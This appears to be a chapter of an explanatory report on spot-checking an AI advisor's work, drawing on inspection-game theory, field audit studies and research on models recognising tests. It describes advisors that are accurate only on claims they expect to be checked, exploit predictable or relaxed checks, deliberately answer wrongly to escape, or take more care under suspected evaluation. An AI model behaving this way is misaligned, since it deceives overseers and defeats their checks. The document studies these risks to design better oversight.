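Random checks also take time to correct an advisor that gives bad advice repeatedly. Christiano calculates that if people give feedback on a random 1% of a system's decisions, the system will make an average of 99 bad decisions before one gets feedback. But the number can be higher. If a leader has one memo in a hundred checked thoroughly, there is a 5% chance that nearly 300 bad memos will get through before the first correction. A system that needs ten corrections to learn a lesson would make about 1,000 bad decisions.

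Whether this is acceptable depends on how much harm each decision can do. Christiano calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions and only the average over a long period matters. If each bad memo wastes two days of staff time, 99 of them waste 198 days, which a large ministry could absorb. If a bad memo can leave a province without fuel in January, even one may be unacceptable.

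He also gives a mathematical version. The aim is for the total loss, compared with using a well-behaved system, to grow no faster than

ρ × k × √T

where ρ is the most that a single decision can cost, k is the number of decisions that pass before the system can learn from its mistakes, and T is the total number of decisions. Making four times as many decisions then only doubles the limit on the total loss, so the limit on the average loss per decision halves. But the limit is in proportion to ρ, and it means little if one decision can cost more than the leader can afford to lose. Mathematicians have proved limits of this type for some simple forms of learning. For the neural networks behind current AI systems, Christiano expects something similar to hold but has no proof.

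An advisor can be unsafe even when every decision has low stakes, because many small pieces of bad advice can add up to a disaster if the people checking them do not understand what is going wrong.

An advisor could also be accurate until the stakes are high. Suppose the staff have checked 30 claims in each of 99 routine memos and found no errors. Those 2,970 checks bound its error rate in routine memos at about 0.1%. They put no bound on its error rate in the hundredth memo, which is about the fuel crisis, because that memo's claims were not in the population sampled.

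Christiano imagines aliens who breed humans to solve puzzles. The humans solve them in order to have children, but they also care about other things. If they learned that the aliens used their answers in the outside world, they might give a wrong answer on purpose when it would help them escape. Training that selects only for performance could produce a similar AI system. Christiano calls the scenario somewhat outlandish, but says such a system would lose ground to an honest one every time it gave a bad answer, provided that training continued and could find an honest one. The number of failures would then be limited, but even the first could be disastrous for a leader facing a single crisis.

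A less exotic cause could have the same effect. Crises are rare, so the advisor may have had little chance to learn about them.

The best protection is a large sample from the high-stakes memo itself. This works even if the advisor knows that crises bring more checks, because the bound doesn't require the number of checks to be a surprise. A leader with 20 memos a year and 600 checks could cut the 19 routine memos from 30 checks to 21 each and verify all 200 checkable claims in the important one. A clean result on a routine memo would then allow for up to 25 false claims instead of 17. Time is a harder problem, since a crisis may not leave enough for 200 checks. The staff could instead hide the stakes by asking about the port as if it were routine, but the advisor might then leave out precautions that only make sense in an emergency.

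Rules that relax inspection after a good record give an adaptive advisor a similar opportunity. With 12 checks instead of 30, a memo with a 10% error rate passes 28% of the time instead of 4%. The staff might try to hide the change by giving a random third of memos the full 30 checks and the rest 12, an average of 18. A bad memo would then pass 20% of the time. Checking 18 claims in every memo takes the same effort and lets only 15% through, because each additional check catches fewer bad memos than the one before. The leader saves less effort after a good record, but the advisor has no relaxed period to exploit.

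## Incentives when only some claims are checked

Whether spot checks deter an advisor from making false claims depends on what the advisor gains from a false claim, what it loses if the staff catch one, and how often they check.

### The deterrence threshold

Suppose a false claim gains the advisor g if nobody checks it and costs L if somebody does, while a true claim brings neither gain nor loss. If the staff check each claim with probability p, a false claim has an expected payoff of

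(1 − p)g − pL

Honesty pays when this is negative, which happens when

p > g/(g + L)

If L is nine times g, the threshold is 10%. The staff check 30 of the fuel memo's 200 checkable claims, or 15%, so the advisor does better by being honest. If the list had 400 claims, the same 30 checks would cover only 7.5%, and the advisor would do better by making false claims. Deterring false claims in a longer memo therefore takes proportionally more checks, even though the upper bound on the error rate hardly depends on the length of the list.

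The formula assumes a separate penalty for every false claim, but some penalties, such as replacing the advisor, can happen only once. Suppose the advisor loses 9g if the staff find any false claims, however many, and the staff correct only the ones they find. A single false claim then has an expected payoff of −0.5g. With eight false claims, the advisor expects to keep 6.8g in gains and lose 6.6g to the penalty, so it comes out ahead on average. The staff can prevent this by rejecting the whole memo when they find a false claim, because the advisor then loses its gains from the other false claims too.

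### The inspection game

So far the checking rate has been fixed, but the staff also choose whether to check, and they have little reason to check an honest advisor. Game theorists study this problem with inspection games, which grew out of work on arms control in the 1960s. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) surveys later applications to auditing, insurance and pollution.

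Suppose, as in the example of Deming's rule, that a check takes an hour and an unnoticed false claim causes 20 hours of extra work. If the advisor is always honest, the staff save time by not checking. If they never check, false claims pay. If every claim is false, the staff should check them all, and then honesty pays again. One side always has a reason to change, so the only equilibrium is one in which both act at random. The staff check just often enough that the advisor gains nothing by switching between true and false claims, which is 10% of the time when L is 9g. The advisor makes false claims just often enough that checking and not checking cost the staff the same:

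false share × 20 hours = 1 hour

The false share is therefore 5%, which is also Deming's break-even error rate.

That equation does not include the advisor's penalty. If the leader raises the penalty from 9g to 19g, the share of false claims stays at 5% and the checking rate falls from 10% to 5%. At the old checking rate, the heavier penalty would make the advisor honest. The staff would then find no false claims and check less, until false claims benefited the advisor again. With fewer checks, slightly more false claims would reach the leader, 9.5 per memo instead of 9. To reduce false claims in this game, the leader has to reduce the time each check takes. If the advisor had to cite an exact page for every claim, and this cut a check to half an hour, the share of false claims would fall to 2.5%.

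Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, derive the same result for two AI systems in training: a solver that answers questions and an auditor that decides whether to challenge the answers. In equilibrium,

share of good answers = (reward for a catch − cost of an audit) / (reward for a catch + penalty for a false alarm)

audit rate = solver's gain from a bad answer / solver's penalty when caught

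The solver's penalty affects only the audit rate. Spengler (2014) adds a third player, modelling an inspector, a corrupt official and the client who bribes the official, and finds that higher penalties on clients can even make corruption more likely.

These results assume that both sides settle into the equilibrium, but Agarwal and colleagues note that training generally does not settle into theirs. The staff and the advisor might instead go through cycles, with the staff checking less after a run of good memos and more after a scandal. The chapter *Inspector Leadership* adds that inspected parties obey the rules in the vast majority of cases, which a model built around violations does not explain.

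### Committing to a checking rate

The paradox disappears if the leader commits to a checking rate in advance and the staff keep to it even when they find nothing. The advisor then responds to the announced rate, and a heavier penalty no longer leads the staff to check less. The table compares the two situations for 200 claims, leaving out honest mistakes. The cost includes checking and the extra work caused by false claims that get through.

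| Checking rate | Penalty | Claims checked | Claims false | Cost per memo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff decide as they go | 9g | 10% | 5% | 200 hours |
| Staff decide as they go | 19g | 5% | 5% | 200 hours |
| Leader commits | 9g | Just over 10% | None | About 20 hours |
| Leader commits | 19g | Just over 5% | None | About 10 hours |

If the auditor commits to a checking rate in advance, a heavier penalty saves time and does no harm. Das, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, prove a general version of this result for an agency that pays benefits according to what applicants report. If the penalty doubles, the agency can halve its audit rate without changing anyone's behaviour or its expected income from penalties. The proof assumes that an audit always detects a false report and that the penalty is at least as large as the payment.

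The checking rate should be slightly above the threshold, as one example shows. Half of the applicants deserve a payment of 1 and half deserve 2, and anyone caught overclaiming pays a penalty of 4. Compared with honesty, overclaiming leaves an applicant 1 better off if it succeeds and 3 worse off if it fails, so the threshold is 25%. Above it, everyone is honest. At exactly 25%, the applicants are indifferent and might all overclaim, which would cut the agency's payoff from nearly 1.9 to 0.25.

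The hard part is keeping the commitment to check. After ten clean memos, the staff will see each further check as a wasted hour, and they will be right if each memo is considered alone. The leader can make the rate harder to abandon by publishing it and logging the dice rolls and verdicts. Keeping the rate secret probably would not help. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti (2026) point out in *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* that people respond to the audit rate they believe in. If they underestimate a hidden rate, it deters them less than an announced one would, for the same amount of checking.

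### When the checks can run out

A fixed budget creates another problem if the advisor can see when the staff have spent it. The mathematician Melvin Dresher studied an inspector who has fewer inspections than periods to inspect. The other side can count the inspections and may violate the rules once. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) generalises this model to allow several violations, with the violator keeping its gains from undetected ones.

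Suppose the leader receives ten memos over the winter and the staff have time to check only one thoroughly. If they check the first, the advisor can write whatever it likes in the other nine. According to *Recursive Inspection Games*, the inspector should give the first nine periods equal chances of inspection and make the last period's chance 1 + b times as large, where b is the penalty divided by the gain. With a penalty nine times the gain, each of the first nine memos has a 5% chance of being checked and the last has a 53% chance. Even then, an advisor planning a single false memo can expect about 0.47 of the gain.

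The staff can do better with the same average effort by rolling a 10-sided die for each memo and checking the memo if the die shows 0. Each memo then has a 10% chance of being checked, no matter what happened before, and a false memo has an expected payoff of zero. A slightly higher rate would make honesty strictly better than lying. The drawback is that the workload is unpredictable, with a 7% chance that the staff will have to check three or more memos.

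In von Stengel's model, the inspector's best schedule does not depend on how many violations have gone unnoticed. This helps the staff, who cannot count the false claims they missed. The result holds only if the penalty is proportional to the gain from each violation. If the inspector commits to this schedule in advance, the other side obeys the rules as long as inspections remain, but not afterward.

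### When random audits are worth the cost

Economists call a related problem "costly state verification". In Robert Townsend's *Optimal contracts and competitive markets with costly state verification* (1979), an investor finances a business whose profits only the owner can see, unless the investor pays to verify them. If the investor must either always or never verify a given report, the best contract resembles a loan. The owner makes a fixed payment when profits are high, and the investor verifies only when the owner claims to be unable to pay.

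Verifying a random share of pleas of poverty can be cheaper than verifying all of them. If a false plea saves the owner $10,000 and costs $30,000 when caught, verifying slightly more than a quarter of pleas makes lying unprofitable on average. Dilip Mookherjee and Ivan Png showed in *Optimal Auditing, Insurance, and Redistribution* (1989) that the best audits are random when the audited person dislikes risk and the auditor can commit to a policy. They also found that the auditor should reward people whom an audit proves honest.

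A reward lowers the threshold. If the advisor gains R whenever a check confirms a claim, honesty pays when

p > g/(g + L + R)

A penalty of 4g combined with a reward of 5g therefore deters as effectively as a penalty of 9g alone. But if there is no reward and the advisor loses only the gain it hoped for, the threshold is 100%, so random checks cannot deter it.

Audits also work best on reports that someone would want to fake. Townsend's investor has no reason to verify high profits, and in simulations by Das and colleagues, the best policies almost never audited claims for the lowest payment. An advisor that wants the leader to choose the port gains nothing by understating the port's capacity. The staff could therefore check claims that favour the recommendation more often than claims that count against it. They should still check some claims of the second kind, since they may have misjudged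 what the advisor gains.

### What an AI advisor stands to lose

Agarwal and colleagues say that an AI system has an incentive to do something only when training makes that behaviour more likely. The system can therefore have gains and losses without wanting anything or reasoning about rewards. Under this definition, g is the training reward for a false claim that people find convincing, and L is the penalty when a check exposes it.

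During training, the checking rate needs a margin above the threshold, because penalties from rare checks are a noisy signal. Suppose an unchecked false claim scores +1, a caught one scores −9 and a true claim scores 0. At a checking rate of 11%, false claims average −0.1, but their scores vary so much that the average becomes reliably negative (two standard errors below zero) only after about 4,000 false claims. At 15%, it takes about 200. If each memo has ten false claims, that means about 400 memos at 11% and 20 at 15%.

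However, the provider usually controls the training, rather than the staff, and one government's corrections may be a tiny part of its data. If the provider never uses them, the checks do not change the model.

Replacement is a threat mainly to the provider, which would lose a customer, since the model may have no preference about being replaced. A provider that fears losing the contract has a reason to train for accuracy, but also to train for passing checks, much as KPMG improved only the audits it expected inspectors to see. Replacement can still help the leader even if it deters no one. A leader who drops any advisor with an error in a sample of 30 claims will drop 96% of advisors with a 10% error rate after one memo, compared with 26% of those with a 1% error rate, so the remaining advisors will be more accurate on average.

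Loss of trust matters only to an advisor that values future influence. Suppose being trusted is worth v per memo, a false claim gains the advisor 2v, and an advisor caught in one loses all later influence. At a checking rate of 15%, honesty is the better choice while at least 12 memos remain. With fewer left, the advisor has too little to lose. An advisor that expects an upgrade to replace it next month may already be in this position. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti find the same pattern among people who differ in what they lose when caught. Under a uniform audit rate, those with the least to lose are the last to be deterred, and deterring everyone may not be worth the expense.

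Experiments are needed to determine whether current models respond to threats of this kind. If an advisor doesn't respond, the staff lose the deterrent, but their random sample still measures the advisor's error rate.

### Gains too large to deter

An advisor can gain more from a single false claim than it would lose from the largest available penalty. If the leader can impose a penalty of at most 9 units and a false claim about the channel's depth gains the advisor 100, the probability of checking needed to deter the claim is 100/109, or about 92%. Checking the claim with certainty would still deter the advisor, because it gains nothing from a false claim it knows the staff will catch. This is another reason to verify every decisive claim individually.

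The check also has to come before the decision. If the leader has already sent the tankers, the advisor keeps its gain even when the staff expose the claim. The threshold then becomes g/L, so no checking rate is high enough if the gain g is larger than the penalty L. Agarwal and colleagues use this version for their solver, which keeps its gain from a bad answer even after an audit.

The leader partly determines how much there is to gain from a false claim. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti study lenders and other firms that score applicants, and observe that giving more weight to something easy to fake makes faking it more profitable. Similarly, if the leader decides mainly on unloading capacity, false claims about capacity become more valuable and need more checks.

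An advisor may also have several ways to reach the same goal, such as making a port look better by overstating its capacity or understating the ice. Checking capacity more often does not help if false claims about ice still benefit the advisor. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti prove that when people can fake different, overlapping sets of things and the number of audits has a hard limit, finding the best allocation of audits is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case efficiently. The problem remains manageable when there are only a few kinds of claim.

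### What a deterred advisor does instead

An advisor deterred from making false claims may not replace them with true ones. In an example from Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, a loan applicant can qualify by earning a credential at a cost of 0.6 or by faking a report of assets at a cost of 0.2. Being caught instead of accepted makes the applicant worse off by 2. Faking saves 0.4, so the applicant is better off earning the credential once the detection rate exceeds 0.4/2, or 20%. This is the rule g/(g + L) written in different symbols. The applicant therefore fakes the report at a detection rate of 5% and earns the credential at 40%. If the credential cost more than the loan was worth, an applicant facing the 40% rate would give up instead. An advisor might likewise research a claim more carefully if it can, and otherwise omit the claim or make it too vague to check.

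False alarms give the advisor more reason to leave things out. Suppose the penalty is 9g, and the staff check 15% of claims and, on an obscure subject, wrongly mark half of the true claims they check as false. The advisor then loses 0.68g on average for a true claim, 0.5g for a false one, and nothing for silence. With more checks, it would eventually lose less for true claims than for false ones, but silence would still be best. In Ebrahimi and Franceschetti's model, auditing beyond the level that deters faking only harms honest applicants, and enough of it drives them away. Their results come from theory and simulations of applicants. Neither they nor Das and colleagues ran experiments on language models.

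### Training a model against an auditor

Agarwal and colleagues ran an experiment with two copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small model that writes code. One copy, the solver, either wrote a program for a given problem or abstained. The other, the auditor, read the program and either wrote a test meant to expose a bug or abstained. Both copies' rewards depended on whether the program was correct and what the auditor had done.

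Fixed rewards can weaken the auditor's incentive to look for bugs, so the researchers let a separate algorithm adjust them. After each of 80 rounds, it chose among eight sets of rewards, gradually favouring those that had produced good results. A correct program that the auditor left alone counted as the best result, a missed bug as the worst, and abstaining as slightly good.

At the start of training, 61.9% of the solver's responses to new problems were incorrect programs. Training with adjustable rewards reduced this to 28.6%. With two fixed sets of rewards it ended at 59.8% and 60.8%, and with the solver trained alone it ended at 62.2%. On a separate benchmark of 400 problems, the model trained with adjustable rewards gave incorrect programs for 56.8%, compared with 84.0% for a model trained with a simple fixed reward for correctness. But the adjustable-reward model also abstained much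 more and solved fewer problems overall. A solver trained alone and rewarded for abstaining abstained on nearly every problem.

The experiment's results are encouraging for adjusting rewards during training, but each method had only one training run. The experiment also compared whole sets of rewards, so it does not isolate the effect of a heavier penalty. The researchers decided the rewards by running tests on every program rather than a random sample, so training could penalise errors that the auditor missed. The staff checking the fuel memo, however, cannot penalise the advisor for errors in the 170 claims they leave unchecked.

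## Field studies of people and firms subject to audits

Researchers have studied how village officials, mayors, polluters and taxpayers behave when they expect an audit. In some studies, the researchers could also observe what the auditors did not check, for instance by using satellite data alongside readings from a pollution monitor. Because the subjects were people and firms, it matters whether each result came from fear of punishment or from knowing what the auditors would check.

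### Raising the chance of an audit

In 2003, 608 villages on the Indonesian island of Java were about to surface dirt roads with sand, rock and gravel. A national programme gave a typical village about $8,800, and an elected team of villagers bought the materials and hired the workers. The government's audit agency normally audited about 4% of such projects. *Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) reports an experiment that raised the rate to 100% in randomly chosen subdistricts containing 283 of the villages. These villages learned of the audit after the programme had awarded the money but before construction began. They also learned that the auditors would read out their findings at a public meeting.

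To measure theft in all the villages, Olken sent separate teams of engineers once the roads were finished. They dug ten holes in each road to estimate how much material it contained, and asked suppliers about prices and workers about wages. Olken then compared the estimated cost with what the village said it had spent. Some sand and gravel is always lost in construction, so he also built four short test roads to find out how much.

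In villages with the usual 4% chance of an audit, 27.7% of the reported spending on the road was missing, compared with 19.2% in villages that were certain of an audit. The drop was 8.5 percentage points, or about 30%, with a 95% confidence interval from about zero to 17 points. When Olken compared villages only within the groups he had used for the random draw, the drop shrank to 4.8 points and was no longer statistically significant. This comparison excludes about a quarter of the groups, which contained only audited or only unaudited villages. With culverts and retaining walls included, the drop was about nine points by every method.

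The threat of an audit seems to have mattered more than the auditors' corrections. Auditors visited one village in each subdistrict during construction and did the other audits only after the engineers had measured the roads. The early visits made no significant difference to theft. Each audit cost about $335 and reduced theft by about $468.

Nearly a fifth of the money was still missing where an audit was certain, because an audit does not always lead to punishment. The auditors reported problems in 90% of villages, but most were procedural, such as missing receipts, and would rarely have supported a prosecution. The p in the deterrence formula should therefore be the chance that a false claim is checked, recognised and penalised.

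Olken tested audit rates of only 4% and 100%, but a leader whose staff can check 30 of 200 claims needs to know about rates in between. *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (Avis, Ferraz and Finan, 2017) summarises an experiment in Brazil by Zamboni and Litschig that comes closer to this case. In May 2009 the federal audit office told 120 municipalities that it would audit 30 of them, chosen at random, a year later. This raised their risk of an audit by about 20 percentage points, and the share of purchasing processes that involved waste or corruption fell by about 20%.

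In Java, an increase of 96 points reduced missing spending by about 30%. The countries and measures differ, so the comparison is loose, but it fits Olken's suggestion that auditing a quarter or half of the projects might achieve most of the benefit of auditing them all.

### The effect of a past audit

Avis and colleagues studied how a past audit affects later corruption in Brazilian municipalities. Since 2003 the federal audit office has used public lotteries to choose municipalities, then audited how they spent federal money. By early 2015 it had audited 1,949 of them, 14% more than once. In each of the lotteries from 2006 to 2013, Avis and colleagues compared municipalities that had already had an audit with those getting their first. The auditors found 7.9% fewer acts of corruption in the previously audited municipalities. They found no clear difference in mismanagement, such as badly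 completed documents or poorly stored medical equipment, so audits may deter corruption without making officials more competent.

Avis and colleagues argue that mayors judged the risk of an audit from experience, including their neighbours' experience, which would explain why a past audit mattered. Mayors did not know how many lotteries to expect, because the number varied from one to seven a year with the federal budget. A mayor who knew the odds might have relaxed after an audit, because the municipality was exempt from the next few lotteries. In municipalities with a local AM radio station, each additional neighbour that had been audited was associated with 7.5% less corruption. The figure was 10.4% in those with local television, and there was no effect in those without local media. A separate study by Lichand, Lopes and Medeiros found 5.4% less corruption in health spending in places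 next to an audited municipality.

The 7.9% may understate the programme's full effect, because news of audits also reached municipalities that had never had one. But it counts only what auditors found. Olken's engineers measured the roads independently of the audits, and nobody did anything similar in Brazil, so some of the measured effect could come from mayors who learned to hide theft rather than stopped stealing.

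### Cheating that moves elsewhere

The auditors in Java examined the accounts and the road but not who had been hired to build it. Olken's household survey suggests that officials took advantage of this by giving more of the jobs to relatives. On average, 30% of households had someone in paid work on the project. Relatives of the project head were 14 percentage points more likely to report such work in audited villages than in other villages, and relatives of village officials were 8 points more likely.

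Officials who could no longer steal as much may have handed out jobs instead. They may also have hired relatives because they trusted them to do good work under scrutiny. Olken thinks the second explanation is less likely, since audits did not significantly increase hiring of people with many other social ties, but he calls the evidence suggestive.

Avis and colleagues looked for similar shifts in Brazil and found none. A past audit did not change the mix of embezzlement, rigged purchasing and overcharging that auditors uncovered. Municipalities also did not move spending out of education, health and welfare, where most of the corruption occurred. If mayors had learned to hide corruption in the sectors already audited, second audits that covered more of those sectors would have found less corruption, but they did not.

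The difference may have arisen because Brazilian mayors could not easily predict which programmes the auditors would examine, while the Javanese villages had a letter describing what the audit would cover. Two studies are not enough to establish this, but the possibility is another reason for the staff to sample from the whole list of claims.

Audits can also change what other people do. Olken separately invited hundreds of villagers to the meetings at which officials accounted for the money. Attendance rose by about 40%, but on average missing spending hardly changed. *Monitoring Corruption* (2020), by Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista, builds on the same experiment and finds that greater participation reduced missing spending only in villages without an audit. They argue that a credible audit can undermine people's own efforts to monitor officials. Something similar could happen in the leader's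 office. Officials could stop reading the memo closely because a colleague is checking 30 claims, and so miss that it leaves out the January ice.

### A published schedule

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets limits on particulate pollution, the fine dust and soot in outdoor air. By the agency's 1993 figures, a monitor costs about $41,000 a year to run every day and about $21,000 to run every sixth day, so the EPA lets many sites monitor one day in six. It publishes the monitoring dates before the year begins. Counties that exceed the limits face stricter rules for their factories and may eventually lose approval for highway projects.

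*Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used satellite data from 2001 to 2013 to compare air quality on monitored and unmonitored days near 1,193 sites that were monitored every sixth day. Particulate pollution was 1.6% higher on unmonitored days. It stayed about level across those five days and dipped on the monitored one. Weekends cannot explain the dip, because a six-day cycle falls on every day of the week in turn.

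Other comparisons also point to the monitoring schedule as the cause:

- Zou found no gap around monitors that ran every day.
- He found none around monitors for hazardous pollutants that had no legal limit, although most of them followed the same six-day schedule.
- When sites shut down, the gap around them closed, mainly because pollution rose on the days that used to be monitored.

The average gap was small, but it exceeded 7% in counties where the previous month's particulate level had been above the annual limit of 15 micrograms per cubic metre. There was no gap when the air had been clean. If a 7% gap lasted all year and pollution at ground level followed the satellite's measure, a monitor that ran every sixth day would show an average of 14.5, within the limit, when the true average was 15.3.

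Zou could not identify everyone who responded to the schedule, but local governments probably played a part. When they expect bad air, many of them issue warnings and ask residents to drive less. They were 10% more likely to issue a warning on a monitored day, although the increase amounts to only about 100 of the 6,232 warnings he examined. The satellite data are also limited, because the satellite passes only once a day, at about 10:30 in the morning, and measures the whole column of air below it.

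The gap was less than 0.3% and not statistically significant around sites that ran every third day. More frequent monitoring may therefore help even when everyone knows the dates, though Zou found signs of a response at sites far from any daily monitor. Random dates would make it much harder to clean up only on monitored days. The EPA chose a fixed cycle partly because random dates would be costly to administer, but staff checking a memo can make a random draw with dice in a few minutes.

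The EPA Office of Inspector General (2025), in an evaluation concerned with underreported pollution, describes air-monitoring sites that still run on predictable schedules of once every three, six or 12 days. Even daily monitoring can be evaded if the local government can switch the monitor off. Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, developed a test for whether local governments skip monitoring when they expect the air to get worse. If they do, the missing readings would have shown more pollution than the recorded ones. Similarly, the claims for which an advisor supplies no source may be less reliable than the claims it does source.

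Predictable timing may also make the effect of audits short-lived. Avis and colleagues cite a study of Puerto Rico in which audit reports released just before an election reduced municipal corruption, but the reduction faded in later rounds. They note that Brazilian politicians, unlike those in Puerto Rico, could not anticipate their audits.

### Income that someone else has already reported

An advisor that is accurate on claims that are easy to check may be much less accurate on the rest, as people were in a Danish tax experiment. Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011), in *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, studied a representative sample of more than 40,000 taxpayers. The tax authority thoroughly audited a random half of them and deliberately did not audit the other half.

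Employers, banks and other third parties report most Danish income to the tax authority. According to the working-paper version, *Unwilling or unable to cheat?*, taxpayers evaded tax on 0.3% of this income and on 37% of the income that only they reported.

About 95% of all income was reported by third parties, so the overall evasion rate was only about 2%, but nearly nine tenths of the evasion was in the other 5%. An auditor who sampled only third-party-reported income would have measured its error rate correctly but learned almost nothing about where the evasion was. The ratio between the two evasion rates was also far above 3.3, roughly the most the leader could accept in the earlier fuel memo example.

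The Danish ratio is not an estimate for an AI advisor, because taxpayers keep the tax they evade and an advisor does not. The ratio also compares kinds of income that were not assigned at random, and people who earn mostly self-reported income may differ from other taxpayers. Audits can also miss hidden income, in which case the true rate for self-reported income was above 37%. Since the auditors were able to check this income, it is closer to the memo's claims about a supplier's storage tanks, which someone could verify by travelling abroad, than to claims nobody can check.

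The roads in Java show a similar pattern. Villages reported almost the same prices for materials and labour as the surveyors found, but they overstated the quantities, which accounted for all of the missing money. Anyone can check the price of gravel with a supplier, but measuring how much gravel is in a road requires digging holes in it.

In the year after the Danish audits, the authority sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen taxpayers in both groups. Kleven and colleagues report that the letters led people to declare more self-reported income, and that letters stating a higher probability of an audit had a larger effect. A past audit also raised self-reported income substantially, which they attribute to people revising their beliefs about the chance of detection. Avis and colleagues give the same explanation for Brazil. These findings suggest that the announced rate and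 the experience of being checked both matter, at least to people.

The staff can apply the Danish finding by getting records directly from third parties. If the harbour master sends them the port's log before the advisor writes its memo, and the advisor has been told this, its claims about past closures are like a Danish employee's wages, which the employer has already reported to the tax authority.

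### Who checks the checkers

In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants chose and paid the private auditors who measured their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, found that these auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher. In a two-year field experiment, the researchers changed the market for some of the plants so that auditors had an incentive to report accurately. The auditors then falsely reported far fewer of these plants as compliant, and the plants reduced their pollution in response.

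A leader could look for the same pile-up of results just inside a limit. Suppose the staff check 65 claims per memo and accept a memo with up to three errors. If 5% of the advisor's claims are false, an honest checker will find exactly three errors in about 23% of memos and four in about 19%. A checker who often reports three and hardly ever reports four is probably overlooking the fourth error, which would get the memo rejected. Seeing this pattern clearly would take a few dozen memos. Rechecking a random sample of the checker's work would be faster and would also show which errors the checker let through.

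Olken could test his auditors in this way because his engineers filled in the same checklist without sharing their results. The two sets of scores were positively correlated. Villages that scored one standard deviation higher on the auditors' administrative checklist had 5.5 percentage points less money missing. The auditors' reports were therefore informative, even though officials had an obvious reason to bribe the auditors. Olken warns that bribery may become easier as villages and auditors get to know each other, and suggests rotating the auditors frequently.

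Brazil combines several protections. The audit office recruits through a competitive examination, pays well, and sends auditors out in teams of 10 to 15. A central office randomly selects the projects they inspect. If they find evidence of corruption in another project, they must ask that office for a new order before pursuing it, so an auditor can't easily steer the inspection towards or away from anyone.

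Using a second AI system from the advisor's own provider to check the memo would be the closest parallel to the old system in Gujarat. The provider would gain from a clean result, regardless of how the second system behaves. The leader should therefore choose the checker and pay for it separately.

### Fear of punishment and knowledge of the checks

How much audits deterred people in these studies depended heavily on what they stood to lose. In Java, audits reduced missing spending most, to an estimated 6%, where the village head faced re-election within two years. In Brazil, a past audit made a later police crackdown or conviction about 20% more likely, and Avis and colleagues, using a model fitted to their data, attribute 72% of the fall in corruption to fear of legal consequences. An AI advisor faces neither elections nor prison, so the reductions of 30% in Java and 8% in Brazil are no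 guide to how much spot-checks would improve its accuracy.

NBER's *Evidence from a Tax Audit Experiment in Denmark* (2010) reports the researchers' conclusion that low evasion in advanced economies has more to do with third-party reporting than with moral reluctance to cheat. Danish taxpayers had a financial motive to hide income, but their evasion differed sharply between self-reported income and income reported by third parties because they knew what the tax authority could already see.

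Zou's comparisons show more clearly that the response required both a known schedule and a reason to use it. There was no gap around the hazardous-pollutant monitors, where polluters knew the dates but had no legal limit to worry about, or around the daily monitors, where there was a limit but no unmonitored day. None of the five studies shows that knowing about the checks changes behaviour without an incentive.

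An AI advisor could acquire this incentive simply by being trained on corrections that cover only the claims staff check. The difference in accuracy between its checked and unchecked claims could then grow.

The staff can look for such a gap without knowing anything about the advisor's motives. If they have always checked the memo's main text and never its appendices, they could draw 100 claims at random from each. Two errors in the main text and 12 in the appendices would be strong evidence of a difference, but would not show whether the old checks had caused it, since the appendices may cover harder subjects. Zou could rule out such explanations because the calendar determined when the monitors ran, regardless of how difficult the day was. To do the same, the staff would have to choose half of the sections at random, announce that they will check those, and then secretly check some claims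 from the other half as well.

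## Experiments on AI models that respond to being checked

Some polluters seem to have exploited a published monitoring schedule. To exploit spot-checks in the same way, an AI advisor would have to recognise that someone may check its work, predict which claims they will check, and write different claims as a result. Researchers have measured how well models recognise tests, and they have caught models cheating on tests they could read, but there is much less evidence on whether models can predict a hidden selection. The advisor cannot predict the selection if the staff choose claims by rolling dice after the memo is finished.

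Suppose a leader's staff try out an AI advisor on practice memos to which they already know the answers. If the advisor takes more care when it suspects a test, it will look more accurate than it is in ordinary use, which can mislead the leader.

### Recognising a test

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to tell tests from real use. They collected 746 transcripts of AI systems at work, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. Each model read the transcripts and answered up to five questions about each one, such as whether someone would use the output or score it. They picked the questions separately for each model, because a question that worked well for one model could be nearly useless for another.

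One study measured the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing would score 50%. The models scored between 76% and 89%, and the newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each scored higher than the same company's older ones. Li and colleagues report that in an earlier benchmark of nine models by Needham and colleagues (2025), the best score was 83% overall and 95% on transcripts of AI agents carrying out tasks.

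Part of the score may reflect how the researchers assembled the transcripts. Chats made up 76% of the test transcripts and 56% of the real ones, so a model that called every chat a test would score 60%. The study also measures how well models can spot a test when asked, but a model that can do this may never consider the question while writing a memo.

If the advisor did use this ability, practice memos could make it look much more reliable than it is. Suppose it scores 89% and treats the most test-like fifth of real memos as tests. If its ratings of real and practice memos follow bell curves of equal width, it will also treat about 81% of practice memos as tests. If its error rate is 2% when it suspects a test and 10% otherwise, its average error rate will be 3.5% on practice memos and 8.4% on real ones. Random checks of finished real memos avoid this problem.

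### Models that mention being tested

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers can search it for remarks about tests. In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, found that OpenAI's o3 sometimes wrote that a task looked like a test of alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) traces these remarks to one stage of o3's training, which came before any safety training and rewarded success at difficult tasks. The stage included no alignment tests, yet the share of alignment-test samples with such remarks rose from 2% to 20.6%.

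The table adds figures for newer models, taken from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a report on the model's safety tests. Only figures from the same test are comparable.

| Test | Model | Samples that mention being tested |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Apollo's alignment tests | o3, early in the training stage | 2% |
| OpenAI and Apollo's alignment tests | o3, late in the training stage | 20.6% |
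| Apollo's tests for deception and sabotage | GPT-5.5 | 27.7% |
| Apollo's tests for deception and sabotage | GPT-6 Astra, same reasoning effort | 41.1% |
| Apollo's tests for deception and sabotage | GPT-6 Astra, maximum effort | 50.6% |
| Replayed coding tasks | GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.8% |
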